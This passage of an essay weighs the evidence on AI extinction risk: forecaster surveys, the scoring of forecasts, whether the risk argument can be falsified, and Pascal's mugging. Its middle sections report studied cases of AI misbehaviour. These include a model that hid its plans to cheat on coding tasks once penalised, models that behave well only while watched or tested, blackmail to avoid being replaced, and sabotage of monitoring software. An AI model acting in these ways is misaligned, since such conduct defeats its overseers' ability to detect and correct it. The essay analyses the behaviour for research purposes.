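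The panel's estimates are at least roughly consistent with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the specialists' overall estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If we assume a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, their estimates for the two scenarios combine to 0.31% for 2030 (0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%) and 2% for 2050. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, and real progress could fall between the two scenarios. Still, answers that only expressed a mood would be less likely to fit together so well. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because they would fit just as well if they were all ten times too high or too low.

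Superforecasters also think AI is likely to cause serious harm. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among specialists and 35% among the public.

### Asking AI researchers in bulk

A panel of a few hundred people might be unrepresentative, so others have tried to survey the whole field. Katja Grace has led the largest series of these surveys for the research group AI Impacts. The group's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 round, which was released in 2026. Alexander cited this round against the idea that companies invented the danger. A majority of respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

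Differences in question and method may explain why that majority seems to conflict with the XPT, where the median AI expert said 3%. The XPT's figure was for extinction by 2100, whereas Grace's question also covered humanity permanently losing control. XPT participants had also spent months discussing the subject, while survey respondents answered on their own.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Wording affected dates far more. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates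 should be close together, and many respondents can't have had a settled view of the timing.

The other common complaint is low response rates. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 round had taken part, and suspected that unworried researchers hadn't responded. In principle, the share of the field putting the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85% do, to 93%, if all of them do.

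More realistic assumptions lower the estimate less. If 45% of respondents were worried, a middle figure, and worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, then about 29% of the whole field would be worried, which is still far too many to dismiss as a fringe. Grace and colleagues also checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But this check can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, because it can only compare groups the surveyors could identify in advance.

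The problem is worse when people volunteer because they are interested in risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk, and notes that those who volunteered may be more concerned than other experts. It also notes that they have no record as forecasters.

AI researchers in general now have a limited forecasting record, and it is poor. In the 2024 round, Todd reports, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI's solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Institute's panel had been divided over a similar question in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance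 of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Evidently, people can know how AI works without knowing how fast it will improve. These errors were all underestimates, so they don't suggest that researchers exaggerate AI's power.

Most researchers also don't know the safety literature well. Field tested how 111 people with machine-learning experience reacted to warnings and asked what they already knew. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to stay running and acquire resources. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may have made them sceptical, but the lack of concern could equally have come first, because people who find a danger far-fetched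 seldom read much about it. Either way, most people who answer surveys of AI researchers haven't examined the argument closely.

### Forecasts over decades

Superforecasters usually build their records on questions that resolve within a year or two. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its own tournament, it had little evidence that their skill extends to longer-range questions. The best test would be to check how forecasts made decades ago turned out.

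In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that political experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can improve 25-year forecasts in some subjects but not in others, and nobody could have been sure beforehand where it would help.

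AI extinction is much harder to forecast than either. Most countries without nuclear weapons in 1988 still had none 25 years later, so a forecaster could do fairly well by expecting little to change. Since 2022, forecasters have typically erred about AI by expecting too little change.

### Could anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' past scores to decide whether to believe one who gives AI extinction a 1% chance or one who gives it one in a million, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. Forecaster G also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different questions.

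Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, each would have to answer around a trillion. F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly, so luck on the others outweighs the difference.

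Most of that luck disappears if F and G answer the *same* questions. On 99% of them they then give identical forecasts and get identical scores. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average lead per question is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, and the standard deviation of that lead, which measures how much it varies from question to question, is about ε/2, or 0.005. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the average lead must be at least 1.645 times 0.005/√N. So

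√N = 1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025 ≈ 329, and N ≈ 108,000

The Brier score requires about 80,000 questions, which is still far more than any tournament asks, but roughly a thousand times fewer than a hundred million and over ten million times fewer than a trillion. The organisers could reduce the number further by asking only about unlikely events. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule.

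Fewer than 1,100 questions are enough to catch the error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. In their example, G exaggerates mildly, since the events G rounds up to 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events is much easier to expose. Suppose they give 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred questions can cast serious doubt on a habit that Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable". Casting the same doubt on a forecast of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, would take nearly 800 such events.

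The events do have to be independent. Three hundred questions about whether particular banks will fail this year are not independent, because one financial crisis could make many of the banks fail.

Passing this test would show that a forecaster can handle rare events such as coups, eruptions and plane crashes. But a forecaster could do well just by looking up how often those happen, and no such record exists for superintelligence destroying its makers. Failing the test would be more informative, because someone who gives every remote possibility a 1% chance has probably done the same with AI. The test is of little use for judging Hubinger's estimate, though, because 10% is not a tiny probability. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance may be accurate about volcanoes and still be wrong about whether companies can control what they build.

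## Whether the claim can be tested in advance

Evidence about whether companies can control the AI systems they build would have to come from the systems themselves. Barnett and colleagues complain that no such evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about the AIs that companies have already trained, and they don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that predicts only what superintelligence will do "functionally unfalsifiable".

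Barnett and colleagues find the evidence so far reassuring, because millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could explain away a coworker's kindness in the same way. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always maintained that the new evidence fitted their theory.

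In a line-by-line response to the essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. defended the book on this point. S.K. argued that no known model could take over the world or survive without human help, so even a model that aimed to take over would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides should expect no attempts.

The opposite claim, that superintelligence will be harmless, can't be tested until someone builds one either, so a rule against untestable claims would make us reject both. Barnett and colleagues would probably say that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the stranger hypothesis, such as that the coworker has poisoned the cookies. But that argument depends on how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. We know poisoning is unlikely because people have eaten a great many cookies from their coworkers and hardly any contained poison, whereas we have no similar record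 of AIs that could have seized power and chose not to.

Some defenders of the arguments for AI risk say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. In chess, that confidence is justified because the program has already beaten thousands of people. People who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will be next week. Someone who is sure how AI development will end should likewise be able to predict something about the years before.

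### What an observation is worth

Strictly speaking, an observation falsifies a theory only by contradicting it, but weaker evidence can still make the theory less probable. Suppose a reader gives the risk argument a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns something that was half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 1 to 2 lowers her odds to 1 to 18, or a probability of 5.3%.

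Yudkowsky and Soares's reply about friendly chatbots moves the ratio closer to 1, and at 1 an observation changes nothing. Suppose researchers give a new model a demanding test of its conduct. A safe model has a 90% chance of passing. Some dangerous models would reveal themselves and have only a 30% chance of passing. Others would be patient, behaving well until they were strong enough to win. These would also pass 90% of the time. The table shows where a reader who starts at 10% should end up, depending on what share of dangerous models she expects to be patient.

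| Share of dangerous models that are patient | Her estimate if the model passes | Her estimate if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6% | 44% |
| Half | 6.9% | 31% |
| Nine in ten | 9.4% | 15% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If every dangerous model would be patient, no test result matters. A defender of the risk argument who takes that view can ignore a pass but must also ignore a failure, so a model that resorts to blackmail in an experiment is no evidence for the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when they behave well, but say that the bad behaviour listed in their online appendix looks just like what their theory predicts. These positions can be consistent, because failures can reasonably count for more than passes. In the second row, a failure multiplies the odds by four while a pass cuts them by only a third. But it would be inconsistent to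 give passes no weight at all.

If models keep passing, a reader who expected half of dangerous models to be patient should gradually lower her estimate of the danger to 5.3% and keep it there. By then she has ruled out nearly all the impatient models, and she can't learn anything about the patient ones from more tests of this kind. So a defender can honestly come to hold a theory that further good behaviour doesn't weaken, but only after earlier good behaviour has lowered her estimate.

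A claim that can't be tested yet may still be true, but the lack of a test is a reason not to be very confident in it. To go from 10% to 95%, a person needs evidence that, taken together, is 171 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who says we can learn almost nothing from present models can't have become that confident by observing them. Their confidence must come from theoretical arguments or from a starting probability much higher than 10%, and other people are entitled to ask how well either has been checked.

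### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares give present models so little weight because they think engineers can test their ideas only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point, "on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that can easily be shut down and AIs that can wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to spend a long time in between, as Microsoft does now, and people can notice and fix faults during that time. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

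Even if AI improves gradually, some system will be the first that could overpower humanity. But gradual progress makes the last harmless system much more like the first dangerous one, and the main difference between them may be the opportunity. A cashier who is honest with $50 in the till may not be honest with $5 million in the vault. Researchers can stage a false opportunity and see what a model does, but the test works only if the model is fooled. S.K. thinks the most advanced models probably know when people are testing them.

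The first-try argument also depends on dangerous AIs judging their chances well. Suppose companies build ten generations of AI that would all like to take over, and each has a 30% chance of trying too early, failing and being noticed. If the generations were independent, the chance that none of them did so would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. They wouldn't be independent, since a training method that produced one patient AI might produce ten. Still, an AI with uneven abilities, which is what Pinker expects, might plot a takeover before it was good at judging whether the plot would work. That would give people a warning, but they would have to act on it.

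"AI 2027" describes how a company could test and release a series of models without noticing misalignment. As S.K. recounts it, a model called Agent-3 is already misaligned, but nobody notices because it no longer reasons in text that researchers can read. Researchers find out only when its successor turns against them. S.K. also quotes the scenario's concession that misalignment will be much easier to notice if such AIs still reason in mostly honest English. Researchers can already test whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to what it does.

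### Two readings of present models

OpenAI researchers ran such a test on a model that cheated at coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised it heavily for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but often went on cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

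A defender can fairly cite this experiment as evidence that training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. A critic can reply that the model may not have been plotting anything and may just have learned not to write down what was penalised. The researchers also caught the hidden cheating, and they recommend against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning, which is the kind of correction Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Both readings can be right, because the experiment is better evidence about how far to trust a clean record than about what models want.

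Suppose a company tempts a new model to sabotage the software that monitors it, and the model leaves the software alone. That result should lower a reader's estimate of the danger a little, and more if she could be sure that the model hadn't recognised the test.

Comparisons between companies could also be read in two ways. If one company's model cheated in 1% of test runs and another's in 50%, a critic would point out that the first company had nearly eliminated cheating, which suggests that cheating is an engineering fault the second could fix. A defender would point out that even the better model still cheated sometimes, and that a model that had learned to recognise tests would also score well. Testers could better distinguish between the two views by comparing cheating rates in runs where a model had good reason to think someone was checking with rates in runs where it didn't.

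Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix lists real incidents, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They attribute these to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues think "human drives" fit better, since Hitler was human and people cheat too. S.K. argues that nobody can explain GPT-4o's obsession with spirals in human terms, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, because humans have committed genocide.

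The "human drives" theory can explain almost any behaviour, which is the same fault Barnett and colleagues find in its rival. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done or imagined. The incidents can count as evidence for either theory only if its supporters say beforehand which behaviour it makes unlikely.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on scheming, meaning an AI's covert pursuit of goals its makers didn't intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read human abilities into animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A critic can conclude that reports of scheming models are weak evidence, but a defender can agree and still point out that this isn't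 evidence that models don't scheme.

Better experimental controls would help both sides. Suppose a model blackmails an engineer in 40% of runs when it learns that the engineer will replace it. If it also does so in 38% of runs when nobody plans to replace it, a wish to survive explains very little of the blackmail. If the second figure is 1%, the threat of replacement clearly matters, though the model might still be acting out a familiar story about AI.

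### Predictions with dates

Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about AI progress back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The original sources make Pinker's record look somewhat better than Alexander does. When Alexander argued in 2022 that larger models would stop making their predecessors' blunders, Pinker gave a wrong but hedged answer, "Perhaps, though I doubt it" (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but it will improve" (Harvard Gazette, 2023, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*).

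Pinker's broader predictions are harder to test. He told the Harvard Gazette that we "probably always will have" devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not others. That would stay true as long as humans kept one advantage, however trivial, even if AI ran every laboratory and army. In 2022 he also predicted that there would be no superintelligence or existential threat, "just better and better gadgets", but gave no date. A defender of the arguments for existential risk could fairly call this unfalsifiable too.

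*AI 2027* is much easier to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to make their scenario as concrete and quantitative as possible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened in its first year.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
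| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. They were assessing their own predictions, but outsiders have also been impressed. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

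The forecasts have since moved in both directions. During 2025 the forecasters came to expect slower progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

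Less than three months later, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

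These revisions show that evidence can contradict the theory, but they are also a reason for caution about the new date. Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why their model had failed, and one of their new forecasts keeps the same model and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate. That estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold.

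Nearly all of this evidence concerns premise one, how powerful AI will become. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade a claim of alignment until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* did predict that models would flatter their users and lie in a few rigged demonstrations, but would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists MechaHitler as a possible counterexample. Grading these predictions reveals little about whether AI will kill anyone.

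Pinker points out that in the ending where everyone dies, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases and ends poverty before it attacks. During that period, a doomed world would look the same as a safe one, so good news couldn't count against the scenario. Pinker also pointed out in November that 2027 was about six weeks away. But 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, not a deadline, and their median dates were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one and still have only a 20% chance, in which case the prediction would be wrong four times out of five.

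Some recent warnings have closer dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports one researcher's view that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The word "could" makes this hard to score. Shlegeris's forecast, which Wennerberg quotes, is more specific. It gives a chance of about 20% that AI will have ended normal life within a year. Suppose a reader is evenly divided between that forecast and a sceptic who puts the chance near zero. If life is still normal in November 2027, her confidence that the forecaster is right should fall from 50% to 44%. If the forecaster repeats the prediction each year and life is still normal after five years, it should fall to about 25%.

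### Earlier prophets of doom

Many critics think that nearly all past warnings of technological catastrophe were wrong, so the one about AI probably is too. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the present alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" and sees the history of technology as full of apocalyptic warnings.

The strength of that argument depends on which past warnings are compared with warnings about AI. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and they were right. A list of religious prophecies would make AI catastrophe look almost impossible, but a list of scientists' warnings about products they had studied would have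 a mixed record. Critics who cite failed warnings should say how they chose them and whether they counted warnings that people heeded in time.

Aaronson describes how a sensible habit of dismissing alarm can fail. In February 2020, serious people felt obliged to explain why Covid-19 wouldn't spread as a simple projection suggested, because the conclusion seemed absurd. By March they were asking why nobody had prepared. Aaronson grants that the February attitude is often the better one, as it was with the Year-2000 bug and many outbreaks that fizzled. If few past warnings came true, that is a good reason to start with a low probability, but we still have to examine the new case.

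A further problem is that nobody could look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true. Every past prediction of it would have failed, however dangerous the world was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call a related effect the *Anthropic Shadow*. People tend to underestimate how often a kind of disaster happens if it usually leaves no one to record it.

Surviving a risky technology is some evidence that it was relatively safe. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop a risky technology. For half of them it has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and for the other half a 10% chance. About 50 of the first group survive and 450 of the second. Only one in ten survivors belongs to the high-risk group, so survivors have good reason to think their technology was one of the safer ones. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who lives because an entire firing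 squad missed. The prisoner should still want an explanation, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if he had died.

Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can answer that we know of only one civilisation, and that philosophers disagree about whether our own existence should count as evidence. The dispute matters for nuclear war, which humanity has avoided for eight decades while having the weapons to fight one. It matters much less for AI, because no system so far could have killed everyone, so our survival is not evidence about the risk from AI on either view.

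Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects them. If companies are losing control of AI, and some dangerous systems cause harm before they are too powerful to stop, accidents should become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more powerful. Ten years of much stronger AI without any such accidents would be good evidence against premise two.

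## Whether a tiny chance of total loss should rule a decision

Governments and researchers can't wait ten years for such evidence before deciding what to do about AI, and many defenders of the risk argument decide by expected value. Gowers does so in explaining why he agreed to advise Tsimerman's institute. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, doing so is surely worthwhile because it saves over eight million lives in expectation. He means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to 8.2 million lives. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of its own size would save only a tenth as many.

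The figure becomes much larger if future people count too. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, whose work is summarized in *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, assumes a steady population of 11 billion and an average life of 80 years, which implies about 137 million births a year. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, Gowers's 0.1 percentage points would save about 137 billion lives in expectation. If it would last a billion years, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save about 137,000. The estimate has no natural upper limit, since people might also settle other planets.

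This is why critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because the believer stands to gain infinite happiness. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the bet is worth taking even if God's existence seems very doubtful. Someone who uses the billion-year figure can likewise treat nearly any chance of preventing extinction as more important than anything else.

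### A mugger without a gun

The number of future lives is finite, so a closer comparison is *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). Yudkowsky had named the problem in a blog post two years earlier.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with more money. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. So the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. At those odds, the expected payout is twice what Pascal would give up. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

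The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal holds that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 days, in exchange for one. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and gives him the wallet.

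When the mugger offered money, Pascal thought larger promises were less likely to come true. This was a good defence, but he abandoned it when the mugger offered happy days. He gave every possible promise the same probability and let the mugger choose the promise. If he had judged a promise ten times as large to be at least ten times less likely, the mugger could not have improved the offer by adding zeros. Defenders who multiply the number of future people by a thousand should also ask whether such a large future is less likely. Gowers's figure of eight million doesn't have this problem, because he counts only people who are already alive.

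### Accept the bet, ignore it or cap the prize

Pascal's defence works only if the probability falls as fast as the prize grows. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which the odds are known. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1% smaller, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

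Anyone who rejects this result must either refuse a swap at some point or deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends taking all the swaps. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain gain or loss.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough gain can be better than a certain, modest one. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic chooses the research. Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong but thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must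 accept at least one of two odd results. One is that their ranking of two gambles can change when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number. The other is that, at some point, no prize is large enough to make up for an imperceptible fall in its probability.

Wilkinson also gives little weight to our intuitions about small chances, because people judge such chances badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

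Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics should in practice spend all their effort pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. Critics of Pascal's wager point out that some other god might punish Christians, which could offset the chance of a reward, but Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances cancelled exactly. So a fanatic has no particular reason to end up working on AI safety, since a religion or a strange piece of physics might offer more value.

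Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton's best argument, as Wilkinson explains it, is that maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same bet many times, because gains and losses average out, but that people live only once. Pascal would need to meet about 10 quadrillion such muggers before he could expect one of them to pay.

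The difficulty is deciding which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people of that age didn't worry about. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. Monton lets each person choose a threshold, within reason.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that whatever the threshold, the answer can depend on how somebody describes the danger. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Somebody could divide that into 200 ways it might happen, each with a chance of one in 20,000, and use Buffon's rule to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which groups the worst outcomes before comparing their total probability with the threshold. But if the total falls below it, a trivial benefit in the ordinary case will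 still outweigh any disaster, however many people it would kill.

A cap on value avoids fanaticism without ignoring any probability. If nothing can be better than saving a trillion lives, then a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger keeps even his most extravagant promise is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life. The cap also explains why the dying man should eventually refuse the devil's offers, since more happy years add almost nothing once he has been promised enough of them.

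However, a cap makes the value of helping people depend on unrelated events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that many wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. If these had already brought the universe close to the cap, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly matter. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to defend, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because others have already suffered. Yet fanaticism arises for losses as well as gains. As Russell (2021) defines it in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, it includes making large sacrifices to very slightly lower the chance of an extreme disaster.

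All three approaches allow Gowers's calculation. His reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is one chance in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold, and eight billion lives are far below a cap of a trillion. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore dismiss a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion-year future and still accept Gowers's estimate of eight million expected lives saved. It would be better to question whether mathematicians can lower the risk by that much.

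### How small the chance of disaster is

Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within a decade is at least about 1% a year. Many homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that, and nobody considers them victims of Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they grant that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be a top priority. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that many existential risks appear to be above any reasonable threshold. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, isn't asking anyone to act on a tiny chance, because he puts the risk above 95%, though that estimate may be badly wrong.

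At one in a million, the comparison is much fairer. The expected loss is still about 8,200 lives, counting only people now alive, so a government that would spend $1 million to save a life should, by expected value, spend up to $8 billion to remove the risk. Buffon would tell it to spend nothing. But a critic needs to be confident that the risk is that small after allowing for mistakes in the reasoning, and Ord and colleagues showed that one good argument rarely justifies that confidence.

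Fire insurance is also an imperfect comparison because the insurer pays if the house burns down, whereas someone who spends a career on AI safety may fail to prevent the disaster, or may work to prevent one that would never have happened.

### The chance that one person prevents it

Suppose 1,000 mathematicians, contributing equally, together reduce the risk of extinction by Gowers's 0.1 percentage points. Each then has about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, which is worth about 8,200 lives in expectation. But even if the chance of disaster is 10%, each career will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

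The probabilities are smaller still for a single donor. Kosonen estimates, conservatively in her view, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. She assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. At that rate, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by one in ten billion and saves about 0.8 lives on average among people now alive. The same donation would save about 2.5 lives if it bought bednets through a malaria charity, so that is the better choice for a donor who cares only about people now alive. In a separate calculation that includes future people, Kosonen finds that AI safety does better if humanity lasts at least another 265 years.

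So a small donor's decision can resemble Pascal's mugging even when the danger itself doesn't. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story in a modern pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on claims of magical powers.

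The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting. One vote very rarely decides an election, but we don't usually say that voters are being mugged. Kosonen makes a similar point about an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose people can launch 100,000 cheap defences, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of stopping it. Under Buffon's rule, no single defence is worth launching, yet if people launch them all, the chance that at least one works is over 99%.

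A reader of the summary objected that a donor controls only her own money, not what everyone else does, so their combined chance of success shouldn't affect her decision. This is a serious problem for an individual who wants to ignore tiny chances but still give to AI safety. The objection hardly applies to a government, which can launch all the defences itself. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term.

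Wilkinson gives a related reply to Monton. Even if each person lives only once, many people make moral decisions, and together they may make enough long-shot bets for some to succeed. This reply works for medical research on a thousand different diseases, but less well for AI safety, because the bets there aren't independent. If powerful AI turns out to be impossible to control, every researcher trying to control it will fail.

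A long shot can still be worth taking. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* argues that spending a career trying to prevent a 1% existential risk can be worthwhile because so much would be lost in a catastrophe. It also suggests thinking of a small probability as a larger one that applies only under certain conditions. For example, a researcher with a one-in-10,000 chance of making the difference might have a 1% chance of succeeding in the one case in 100 where the world needs her help. Splitting the probability this way makes it easier to picture but doesn't change the overall chance.

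### What cutting the risk for one century achieves

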